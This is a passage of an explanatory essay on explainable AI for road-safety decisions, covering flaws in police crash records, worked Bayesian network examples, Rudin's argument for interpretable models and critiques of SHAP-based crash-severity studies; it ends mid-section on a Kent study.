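# Explainable AI for Road-Safety Decisions and the Use of Bayesian Networks

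## Accident data, opaque models and Bayesian networks

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the output of computer models understandable to their users. In road safety, those users are engineers, analysts, police officers and traffic control room operators. Their models learn from records of past accidents to classify accidents by type, predict how serious the injuries will be, or estimate how much a crash will slow traffic. Many of these models do not show how they reach their results. One remedy is to run a second method that explains each prediction afterwards. Another is to choose a model that a person can read directly, and some researchers propose Bayesian networks for this purpose. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

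### The decisions

Road agencies already have a routine for deciding where to spend money. The American National Academies' *Guide for Quantitative Approaches to Systemic Safety Analysis* (2020) breaks it into six steps. An agency first screens its network, ranking sites by how much an improvement might reduce crashes. Engineers then diagnose the high-ranking sites one at a time, using crash records, earlier studies and site visits. They select countermeasures, weigh costs against benefits, prioritize the projects and later check whether crashes fell.

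A prediction that a junction will see many severe injuries is enough to move it up a priority list, but it is little help in choosing a treatment, because that depends on what causes the accidents. A surface with better grip helps where cars slide in the rain but does much less where drivers arrive too fast.

Ranking sites by past crashes also has drawbacks, according to the guide. Agencies improve a site only after people have crashed there, busy urban junctions fill the top of the list, and an agency may pay to treat a crash pattern that would not have recurred anyway. Agencies therefore also look for road features associated with severe crashes and install low-cost treatments at many sites that share them, including sites with no recorded crashes. These risk-based decisions depend more on the model, because the site has no run of past crashes to confirm the prediction.

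Police forces face a similar problem when they decide where to place patrols and speed checks, although a patrol, unlike a roundabout, can be moved the following week. Control-room operators have only minutes to decide. Moriano, Berres and colleagues (2024) worked on detecting accidents automatically so that help sets out sooner, in *Spatiotemporal features of traffic help reduce automatic accident detection time*. An operator deciding whether to send an ambulance cannot visit the site first and has no time for an explanation that takes ten minutes to read.

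### The records

FHWA, the American federal highway agency, lists crash, roadway and traffic-volume data as the inputs to screening. The crash data usually come from forms that police officers fill in. One large dataset, in *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* (2025), covers 1,444,011 crashes from 2017 to 2022 involving 3,069,237 vehicle occupants, with 119 features that describe the crash, the vehicles and the people. In 85.0% of the crashes, nobody had an apparent injury. Crashes with suspected serious injuries make up 1.05% and fatal crashes about 0.22%. A model that always predicted "nobody seriously hurt" would be right for about 98.7% of these crashes but would miss every fatal or suspected serious one, so accuracy alone means very little in this field.

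American police officers grade injuries on a five-level scale, which *Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* (2024) defines. K is a death within 30 days. A is an injury that stops a person from walking, driving or carrying on normal activities. B covers other injuries seen at the scene, C an injury that somebody reports or claims, and O no visible injury. Officers are not doctors, and their grades often differ from medical assessments. *CHOIR* (2026), a paper on predicting injury severity, cites a Wisconsin project that matched 120,534 crash victims to medical records. The police grade agreed with the medical category for 51% of them. Of the people officers had graded A, 38.2% had only the lowest grade of injury on the medical scale. This disagreement is too large to ignore, although matched samples contain too many people who needed treatment for the figures to apply to all crashes.

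Many crashes never enter police records. In Great Britain the police recorded 127,883 casualties in 2025, of whom 1,538 died, according to the research organisation TRL (2026). The count of deaths is nearly complete, but the Department for Transport warns in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2025) that the police never hear of a considerable proportion of non-fatal casualties. The National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026) attributes underreporting to private settlements between drivers, single-vehicle crashes, and damage below the legal threshold for a report. It also describes an extreme case from Malaysia, where a hospital database held 7,625 people injured in crashes and the police database held 362.

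Crashes missing from police records differ from the recorded ones, so a model trained on those records may learn the wrong patterns. *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries* (Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues, 2025) linked police, insurance and hospital records in British Columbia for 2015 to 2019. Police records contained 61.4% of the drivers hospitalised after a collision, 48.1% of the pedestrians and 45.8% of the cyclists. Some of the gap for pedestrians and cyclists may come from the matching, since only about three quarters of the police records for those seriously hurt had enough detail to identify the person. Matching was complete for drivers, so it does not explain their missing records. Hospitalised drivers aged 65 or over had nearly 13 times the odds of appearing in neither police nor insurance records, compared with those aged 45 to 54. Drivers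 who had received income assistance had about two and a half times the odds of other drivers. About half of the injuries that police coded as serious had no matching hospital admission, although the code is supposed to mean that the person was admitted.

Hospital data would be the natural correction, but in British Columbia they lack the collision locations needed to list dangerous sites. This helps to explain why maps of "high-injury networks", the roads where serious crashes concentrate, usually use only police reports, as the Mineta Transportation Institute (2025) in California observes.

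Contributing factors may be both the least reliable fields on the form and the ones an explanation needs most. Officers pick them from a fixed list and, according to the National Academies review, tend to enter the minimum number the form allows. Police had coded alcohol involvement for only 44% of drivers whose hospital records noted alcohol. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) reports that a definition based on indirect signs of tiredness identified nearly three times as many sleep-related involvements as police reports did. A model trained on such forms can underestimate the importance of alcohol or fatigue, and even an accurate explanation of that model will repeat the error.

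The way police record injury severity has also changed. British officers used to judge whether an injury was serious. In many forces, they now select the injury from a list that determines its severity, according to the Welsh Government, which expects this method to be more accurate and consistent. The switch changed the reported severity of casualties in England, so training a model on raw records from before and after it mixes two different measures of severity.

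Traffic feeds have other faults. *A Countrywide Traffic Accident Dataset* (Moosavi, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2019) describes US-Accidents, the best-known public collection, which was built by querying two live map services, MapQuest and Bing, every 90 seconds by day and every 150 seconds by night. The services pass on events from transport departments, police, cameras and road sensors. The first release held 2.25 million accidents, each matched to the weather at the nearest of 1,977 airport stations, with an average gap of about 15 minutes between the accident and the reading. An accident recorded as happening in rain may therefore have happened in dry weather. The dataset also grades severity from 1 to 4, but by the effect on traffic rather than by injury, so two papers on "accident severity" may be measuring different things.

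*Accident Impact Prediction based on a deep convolutional and recurrent neural network* (2024) uses a companion feed of congestion events to measure how much an accident disturbed traffic. The feed records an event when traffic moves more slowly than is typical for that place, so it could show little of a crash's effect on a road that is congested every evening.

### Labels, clusters and two ways to explain

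A label is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, such as "high congestion", and it often has to be derived indirectly. In *Bayesian Network for Analysis and Prediction of Traffic Congestion*, Talluri and Weidl (2024) wanted to predict congestion from Cambridgeshire police records, which contain no measurement of it, so they made labels in two ways. The first used a formula that combines the number of vehicles, the severity of the accident and the speed limit, with the type of road as a further condition. The second counted accidents within 100 metres: fewer than three meant low congestion, three to five medium, and six or more high. Both labels are guesses about where queues form. A high score on the second shows that a model can recognise places with many accidents, but not whether traffic queued there.

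Clustering sorts unlabelled records into groups by similarity, and a person names the groups afterwards. The simplest common method, K-means, starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns every record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records and repeats until nothing changes. *Interpretable Traffic Event Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Yang and Wen, 2023) uses levels of this kind for temperature, with centres at −23.7, −8.6, 6.7, 21.3 and 35.8 degrees Celsius, named severe-cold, cold, cool, warm and hot. The border between "cold" and "cool" lies halfway between their centres, at about −1 degree. This is close to the freezing point of water, but only by coincidence, because the method does not take freezing into account. A reader can find this border and object to it. In deep embedded clustering, however, a neural network learns a compressed form of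 the data together with the groups, so the borders no longer lie on any scale a person would recognise.

A black-box model is one whose steps from input to output a person cannot follow. A deep neural network is the standard example. An analyst can inspect every number in it, but there may be millions of them, and no single one represents anything like "wet road". An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and check, such as a short list of if-then rules. A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to explain a black-box model's output afterwards. The most common method in accident research is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. It might show, for example, how much darkness and the speed limit each added to the predicted risk.

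Using a second method to explain a model raises the problem of faithfulness, meaning how far the explanation matches what the model actually computes. A clear explanation of a black box may describe it incorrectly. An interpretable model largely avoids this problem because its visible structure produces the answer, but it can still be wrong about the road. For example, an engineer can read every line of a rule list trained on the Cambridgeshire congestion labels and still learn nothing about queues.

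### Trust and appropriate reliance

Papers in this field often present explanation as a way to build trust. Yuan and colleagues write that interpretability enhances trust and also lets people correct mistakes and biases, but it can bring one of these benefits without the other. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a model, while appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

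In an invented example that shows the difference, a model recommends treatment at 100 junctions and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, an engineer accepts 64 of the good recommendations and 6 of the bad ones. She also refuses the other 14 bad ones, so she makes 78 correct decisions. When the agency adds an explanation to each recommendation, she accepts 74 of the good ones and 16 of the bad. Her acceptance rate rises from 70% to 90%, and a survey would probably find that she trusts the system more. But she still makes 78 correct decisions, because the explanations persuaded her to accept more recommendations without helping her tell good ones from bad.

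Both aims already appear in the older literature on expert systems (programs from the 1970s onward that imitate a specialist's reasoning). *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes an experiment with MYCIN, an early medical system, in which doctors were very reluctant to take the machine's advice if they did not understand how it had reached it. The review values explanation for convincing such users that the results are correct, but also for finding the faulty piece of knowledge behind a mistake and for catching a right answer that came from a wrong argument. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can show whether an explanation helps people find errors.

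### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network consists of a set of variables joined by arrows and a conditional probability table for each variable. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable's table gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values, so the table for a variable without parents has a single row. The probabilities can come from data, published research or expert judgement.

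Together the two parts fix the probability of every possible combination of values, through one formula:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = product over all i of P(Xi | parents of Xi)

The probability of a particular combination of values for all the variables is found by multiplying one number from each variable's table. This is called the factorisation. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160 numbers, eight for each table. The factorisation relies on an assumption of independence, which is that once the values of a variable's parents are known, only variables downstream of it can give further information about it.

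A user then enters the values she knows, called the evidence, and asks for the probability of a value she does not know. The software adds up the probabilities of the combinations that agree with the evidence and calculates what share of that total comes from those that also include the value she asked about.

In an invented example, 20% of the accidents on a road happen on a wet surface and 10% involve a speeding driver, and the two are independent. In the Bayesian network, both have arrows to a third variable, severe injury. The chance of severe injury in an accident is 0.02 with neither cause, 0.10 with a wet road only, 0.20 with speeding only and 0.25 with both.

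| Road | Driver | Probability of the pair | Chance of severe injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Not speeding | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0144 |
| Wet | Not speeding | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0180 |
| Dry | Speeding | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| Wet | Speeding | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |

Each entry in the last column is the product given by the factorisation, with one number taken from each of the three tables. The column adds up to 0.0534, so a little over 5% of accidents result in severe injury.

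Suppose an analyst learns that an accident caused a severe injury and asks whether the driver was speeding. The two rows with speeding add up to 0.0160 + 0.0050 = 0.0210. Dividing this by 0.0534, the overall probability of a severe injury, gives a 39.3% probability that the driver was speeding, up from 10% before the injury was known.

Then she learns that the road was wet. Only the two wet rows still count, and they add up to 0.0230. The speeding part is 0.0050, so the probability of speeding falls to 21.7%. If the road had been dry, the probability would have risen to 52.6%. If she hadn't known about the injury, learning that the road was wet would have left the probability of speeding at 10%. Because she does know about it, the wet road lowers that probability by providing another possible explanation for the injury. This pattern is called explaining away.

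The probability that this driver was speeding falls from 39.3% to 21.7%, but this does not mean that speeding is harmless in the rain. In the table, speeding on this road raises the chance of severe injury on a wet surface from 0.10 to 0.25. An engineer choosing between a speed camera and a new surface needs to distinguish how likely it is that a driver was speeding from the effect of speeding on injury.

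The same arithmetic can distort the records before any model is fitted to them. A police database holds only crashes that happened and were reported, and severe crashes are more likely to be included. If rain and speeding each make a crash more likely to enter the database, the two can look negatively related within it even if drivers speed just as often in the wet. The example assumes for convenience that rain and speeding are independent, an assumption that would have to be justified with real data.

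### What a reader can inspect, and when it stops being readable

A reader starts with the arrows, and the missing ones are as informative as those present. The example has no arrow between wet road and speeding. A traffic officer who knows that drivers slow down in the rain can see the omission and ask for an arrow without knowing any statistics. The table for speeding then has two rows instead of one. An arrow does not necessarily mean cause and effect, though. Lacave and Díez point out that, mathematically, a link considered by itself has no meaning, and that a causal reading needs a real mechanism behind it.

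A reader can also dispute the tables one number at a time. Somebody with crash-test experience may think 0.25 is too low for speeding on a wet road, change it and see how the results differ. The reader can also test the effect of evidence, as in the earlier change from 10% to 39.3% to 21.7%. Researchers sometimes ask which single combination of the unknown values best accounts for the evidence. For a severe injury on the invented road, it is a wet surface and no speeding, with a probability of 33.7%, followed by speeding on a dry road at 30.0%. The first combination is still wrong about two times in three, so it would be misleading to call it "the explanation".

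This works because the injury table has only four rows. Each yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so ten parents need 1,024. Real variables often have more than two values, which makes the table grow faster. Talluri and Weidl reduced their Cambridgeshire data to four road types, two kinds of weather, two of lighting, three periods of the day, five groups of road user and eight vehicle manoeuvres. If all six variables were parents of casualty severity, its table would have 1,920 rows. That is too many for anyone to read, and most datasets could not fill them. If 100,000 records were spread evenly, each row would have about 52. If 0.22% of the records were fatal, as in the large collection of police crashes, each row would average about a tenth of a death. Since the usual estimate is the proportion of a row's records that were fatal, most rows would give death a probability of zero.

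An analyst can keep the table small by merging categories, removing arrows or assuming a standard form such as the noisy-OR, in which each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect and the effect fails to appear only if every cause fails to produce it. With a noisy-OR, ten yes-or-no causes need eleven numbers, one for each cause and one for everything left out. However, causes can no longer combine in unexpected ways. A noisy-OR fitted to the first three rows of the example would put the chance of severe injury with both causes at 0.265, where the table has 0.25. That difference is small, but a noisy-OR would also hide a combination far more dangerous than its parts, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

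Yuan and colleagues call the Bayesian network a white-box model because its diagram shows the dependencies openly. This description fits the diagram and the tables, but even with short tables, the calculation from evidence to answer can be hard to follow. In the example it meant adding four products, which can be checked by hand, but in a network of twenty yes-or-no variables it may mean summing over hundreds of thousands of combinations. Lacave and Díez consider the main disadvantage of Bayesian networks to be that their reasoning follows the rules of probability rather than imitating human reasoning. This makes it harder to explain than the reasoning of older expert systems, so Bayesian networks need their own explanation methods even more than those systems did.

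## The argument for interpretable models in road safety

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones from the start. Her paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, takes its examples mainly from courts, hospitals, lending and the power grid. The argument carries over fairly easily to roads because police crash records are the sort of data she has in mind. They are tables whose columns, such as lighting or speed limit, already mean something to the people who use them.

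### Why an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the black box and make it unnecessary. Every such explanation must therefore be wrong about some predictions, and its user cannot tell which ones. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of predictions is wrong about the other 10%, which Rudin considers too many for anyone to trust either the explanation or the black box.

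Even if an explanation agreed with a model on every prediction, it could still be wrong about how the model works, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model could use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use race itself. An explanation of a crash model could go wrong in the same way. If the model responds to missing street lights and the explanation to rural location, the two will agree on most crashes, but an engineer who reads the explanation will look for the wrong problem.

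The argument that explanations "must be wrong" applies only to those meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as that the model does not use the driver's age, can be completely true without reproducing the model. How much a 10% error matters also depends on which crashes the explanation gets wrong. Fatal crashes are so rare that an explanation could match the model on 99% of crashes and still misdescribe it on every fatal one.

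### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. If she is right, agencies with such data don't have to accept unfaithful explanations to get accurate predictions. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, yet a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Predictions improved more when the team read the models, found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and corrected them.

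A model with fewer inputs also leaves fewer chances for typing errors. Rudin notes that if 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake. At the same error rate, a crash record with 119 features has a 70% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^119), assuming errors are independent.

Rudin expects good interpretable models to exist in many fields because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Limited data usually allow many such models, and she suspects that a large set will often include one that people can understand. This hypothesis does not guarantee that such a model exists for any particular dataset, and the search can be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed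 to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Recent comparisons give a more mixed picture than the word "myth" suggests. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Averaged over real datasets, black boxes scored 0.917, and an additive model, which draws one readable curve for each feature and sums them, scored 0.900. If the positive cases were severe crashes, the black box would rank the severe crash first in 17 more pairs out of every 1,000. They attribute the gap to interactions between features, which an additive model of this kind cannot represent. Road engineers care about interactions, such as the one between speed and a wet surface, but other interpretable models, including decision trees and Bayesian networks,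 can represent them.

Selbæk and Hammer also rebuilt predictions from SHAP explanations alone and scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. They see this as a reason to keep the accurate black box and explain it, but add that such scores cannot settle questions about auditing or contesting a decision.

The choice among interpretable models can affect performance more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that suits crash data better than accuracy because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. On one dataset, logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.782, while XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358, a single decision tree 0.932, and XGBoost 0.974.

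*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. On 55 datasets, its interpretable models stayed within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model. The interpretable models show how much weight each past case had in a prediction, but a neural network still computes which cases are similar, so Rudin might not accept them as interpretable.

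Rudin suggests two possible rules for governments. The stricter would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule seems worth having for a road agency, because averages over unrelated datasets cannot show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on one county's crashes. The agency would have to fit both kinds of model and compare how many severe crashes each missed.

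### Finding errors

Agencies want explanations for at least four reasons: to find errors in a model or its data, to answer to the public, to let affected people contest a decision, and to choose a countermeasure. These purposes have different requirements, and some do not need an interpretable model.

The New York grid is good evidence for Rudin's view that interpretable models help people find errors. She also cites a neural network for detecting pneumonia that relied on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything in the patient's lungs. A crash-severity model could make a similar mistake with the British records by learning which police forces had switched to the new way of recording injuries. But Rudin concedes that a black box with an explanation would also have exposed the x-ray fault. An interpretable model makes such faults easier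 to find, but an agency could fit one alongside its black box purely to check the data.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue against critics such as Rudin that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often explain a judgement differently from how they reached it, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The article cites an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with an overlay marking the parts of the image that influenced the model than with the black box alone. With the overlay, they were also better at judging when to follow the model and when to overrule it.

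The same article also describes an experiment in which empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. In other experiments, explanations made people more inclined to follow the machine uncritically, or made the human-machine team perform worse. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before they see the machine's. An engineer ranking junctions could easily do either, but a control-room operator probably could not.

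The comparison with human experts is also less reassuring than it seems, because colleagues can question an engineer about a case that her explanation does not fit, and she may change her mind. They cannot question a chart of feature contributions in this way. But a readable model can also create false confidence, because people may find a short list of rules plausible and not check whether the rules are right.

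### Answering to the public and hearing objections

Residents who ask about a road-safety model mostly need to know what data it uses, how often it is right and what the agency does with the results. An agency can publish all of this even if the model is a black box. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than complexity. Rudin thinks COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending, would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it.

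Some proposed systems combine both problems. *A Time-Window GNN-Based Network Partition for Identifying High- and Low-Risk Nodes* (Paradiso, Ziakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 trips recorded by a smartphone app in Athens to sort junctions into groups, partly to help authorities decide where to intervene. The app's maker uses secret algorithms to detect harsh braking and similar events. A graph neural network then combines each junction's data with its neighbours' and turns the result into a list of numbers for clustering. The paper reports better-separated clusters and treats this as an improvement in interpretability. But separation is a statistical property, and a resident could not learn from it why her junction was put in one group rather than another.

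Explaining the neural network alone would not help an investigator much. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related objection by Babic and co-authors, who wrote about medical devices. A system may contain several black boxes, so the investigator would have to piece together partial explanations, and linking accountability to explainability "may prove to be a red herring".

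Contesting a decision is more demanding, but how much more depends on the complaint. Suppose an agency refuses a pedestrian crossing because its model ranks the junction low. If a parent shows that the agency entered the wrong speed limit, staff can correct it, rerun the black-box model and see whether the junction moves up. The result is faithful to the model because the model itself produced it. But the parent may object to the model's reasoning, for example because it relies on recorded injuries and the police never hear about many injured pedestrians. To answer that objection, someone must be able to explain what the model does with those records.

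*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods cannot help people contest decisions at all, since they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. That is too strong for SHAP, which calculates its values from the model's own predictions. But the underlying worry is sound, because the parent could refute an unfaithful explanation without addressing the real reason for the refusal. Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest on this point.

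An interpretable model does not have to be small to serve this purpose. Rudin describes rule sets with hundreds of combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal, so the agency only has to show the person the combination that applied. She is less keen on counterfactual explanations, which give a small change that would have reversed the decision, because that change may not be easy for the person to make. In road safety, such an explanation could be grotesque. The parent might be told, truthfully, that "two more recorded injuries would have qualified this junction", which gives them nothing to act on.

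### Placing a patrol and rebuilding a junction

The fourth reason, choosing a countermeasure, depends on the type of measure. Tennessee's highway patrol began building a crash forecast in the autumn of 2013. The forecast divides the state into areas of 30 square miles and the day into four-hour periods, according to Roads & Bridges' *TRAFFIC SAFETY* (2014). Its inputs include past crashes, weather, special events, home football schedules and the locations of places licensed to sell alcohol, according to data.europa.eu's *CRASH program*. Every week the software produces a map for each of the next seven days, and supervisors use the maps to plan patrols. By 2017 the state was offering the software free to all 95 county sheriffs, according to the Tennessee Department of Safety and Homeland Security's *Tennessee Highway Patrol Provides Predictive Analytics Software to All Tennessee Sheriffs’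 Offices* (2017).

A supervisor can use such a map without knowing why an area is dangerous. Lin (2015) argued about human behaviour in general that "understanding is not necessary for prediction", and this applies to crashes too. If crashes are likely near a stadium on Saturday evening, a patrol waiting nearby will reach them sooner whether drink, crowding or darkness causes them. The department also hopes that the sight of a patrol will prevent crashes, which does require a causal assumption. A police car may slow down speeding drivers but will do little about black ice, so the riskiest place is not always where a patrol prevents the most harm.

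For this decision, then, tested accuracy matters much more than reasons, but Tennessee's published evidence on accuracy is weak. The department says its models are 70% accurate but doesn't define the figure. Most of an area's 42 four-hour periods a week presumably pass without a serious crash, so a model that never predicted a serious crash might be right more than 70% of the time. If the figure means that 70% of crashes happened in periods marked as risky, it would be impressive if a tenth of all periods were marked, but no better than chance if 70% were.

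The department also cites a fall in the death rate from 1.47 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2010 to 1.35 in 2016. That period starts three years before work on the model began, and the announcement includes no comparison with similar roads that officers patrolled in the old way. Forecasts are even harder to score because when a patrol prevents a predicted crash, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A trial that used the forecast in randomly chosen districts or weeks would be much more informative than an explanation of each map.

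Explanations could still affect whether officers use the maps. In a presentation, the Tennessee Highway Patrol (2018) listed "user buy in" among the challenges of predictive analytics. Officers might follow a forecast more readily if they could see that it was based on a football match and heavy rain, although the explanation would not make the forecast more accurate.

An engineer redesigning a junction needs to know what effect her changes would have. Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020) warn in *Big data, traditional data and the tradeoffs between prediction and causality* that the models that predict crashes best may not be the best at uncovering causes, and vice versa. They give the example of a mountain pass where crashes in deep snow cause worse injuries. The snow may be responsible, but cautious drivers may also have stayed at home, leaving the riskier ones on the road. The same problem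 arises with lighting. If engineers light the most dangerous junctions first, lit junctions may go on having more severe crashes than unlit ones. A model can use that pattern to forecast crashes well, but an engineer who responded by removing the lights would probably make the junction more dangerous.

An interpretable model trained on the same records would contain the same misleading pattern, but the pattern would be visible. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and writes that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. Her Rashomon argument adds to the difficulty. If many models predict equally well, one may rely on lighting and another on traffic volume, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model they find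 most interpretable. It is more of a danger for an engineer choosing a treatment, who may pick the model that confirms what she already believed.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, go further and argue that police crash records cannot identify causes at all. Researchers who study only crashes never see the drivers for whom a safety measure worked. Drivers with airbags may also drive more aggressively, so comparing crashed cars with and without airbags would not isolate the airbag's effect. They warn that non-causal associations offer "a false sense of certainty" that may justify expensive or even counterproductive policies. Mannering and colleagues, who are less critical, think that the size of the bias depends on the context and that traditional statistical models have had a measurable effect on safety practice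 despite their flaws.

On either view, the engineer needs evidence from outside the predictive model, and an interpretable model can help her see what to look for. If it associates lighting with severe crashes, she can find out when the lights were installed and compare crashes before and after that date at junctions that got lights and at similar ones that did not.

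## Crash-severity predictors explained after the fact

The main alternative to a Bayesian network is to train an accurate black-box model and then run SHAP on it. These studies usually end with a ranked list of factors and policy advice based on it, such as stricter alcohol limits or better driver training. Rudin objects that the list may not match the model. Several crash studies from 2025 and 2026 contain enough detail to check this, and whether the models predict well enough for their explanations to matter.

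### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In a crash model, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one crash and a baseline prediction.

In an invented example, a speeding driver crashes in the dark. For a similar crash in daylight without speeding, the model predicts a 0.05 risk of severe injury. Darkness alone raises the prediction to 0.09, speeding alone to 0.15, and both together to 0.25. SHAP divides the rise of 0.20 between the two features. Each feature's share depends on which one the analyst adds first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

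| Order | Darkness adds | Speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness first | 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 |
| Speed first | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.13 |

For n features, the credit given to feature i is:

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 30 features, an exact calculation needs predictions for over a billion sets, so software uses shortcuts or a sample.

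The credits always add up to the full difference, but they don't show how the features combine. Darkness alone adds 0.04 and speed alone adds 0.10. Together they add another 0.06, which SHAP splits equally between them. An engineer considering street lights would need to know that, according to the model, daylight would lower the risk by 0.10 for a speeding driver and by 0.04 for a driver within the limit. The 0.07 credited to darkness is the average of these two reductions and isn't accurate for either driver.

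The baseline is usually the average prediction over the whole dataset. To remove a feature, software typically replaces its value with values from other crashes and averages the resulting predictions. When features are correlated, this can produce crashes that never happen, such as one in full daylight at midnight. The model still makes a prediction for such a crash, although its training data included none like it.

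### Two million vehicles in Ohio

*Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection* draws about 2.3 million vehicle records from the Ohio police reports. The researchers removed fields that describe a crash's consequences and classed a record as severe if anyone in the vehicle died or had a suspected serious injury. About 1% of the records were severe. The researchers then ran an automated search over 737 combinations of algorithm, feature selection and settings on four samples of 55,000 records. They kept the 17 features that the search selected in at least three samples.

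Their final model is a ridge logistic regression, which penalises large weights and can be read without SHAP. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored best on one sample, but the margins of error overlapped and the researchers preferred the simpler model. On about two million records not used to train it, the regression ranked a random severe case above a random non-severe one about 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.849). Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy seems right for these data.

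The paper does not report the model's recall (the share of severe cases it flags) or its precision (the share of flagged cases that are severe). When severe cases are this rare, a model can have a good AUC but very low precision. For example, a model with this AUC might flag 73 of 100 severe cases and 2,000 of 10,000 non-severe ones. Only 3.5% of its flags would then be correct.

SHAP ranked location type first, followed by posted speed and contributing circumstances, with alcohol, drugs and distraction lower. The researchers take this as support for the Safe System approach, which puts road design, speed management and vehicle safety ahead of individual fault. The approach may be good policy, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because SHAP averages the size of each feature's contribution over all records and police reported alcohol in only 3.3% of vehicle records.

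In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose alcohol has a weight of 1 and is present in about 3.3% of records, while a road feature has a weight of 0.2 and is present in half of them. Alcohol's mean absolute SHAP value is then 0.064 and the road feature's is 0.10, so the road feature ranks higher even though alcohol has five times the effect where it is present.

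The results for age are harder to interpret. Predicted severity rose with the age of the youngest occupant, with SHAP values from about −0.7 to 1.4. These values cannot be probabilities, but if they are on the log-odds scale usual for logistic regression, 1.4 multiplies the odds of a severe outcome by about four. However, predicted severity fell with the driver's age, and the paper suggests that younger drivers may be more reckless.

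The model uses the driver's age, the occupants' minimum age and their mean age, which are all the same number when somebody drives alone. The average vehicle carried 1.35 people, so at least 65% of vehicles carried only one. For these drivers, only the sum of the three contributions shows how the model responds to age. The plot for driver's age alone could show the effect in the wrong direction.

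### Overlapping features and causes

Tree-based models have the same problem. In *Resilient road safety modeling through spatially disaggregated explainable AI*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained separate random forests on urban and rural crashes in Kent. SHAP attributed severity mainly to behaviour in urban areas and to infrastructure in rural ones, which could lead a council to choose different measures for each. They kept correlated features because tree ensembles tolerate them, which is a fair argument for the predictions but not for the explanations. The variables include both the driver's age and age band, so SHAP may split the credit for age between two columns and rank both below a less important feature that has only one.

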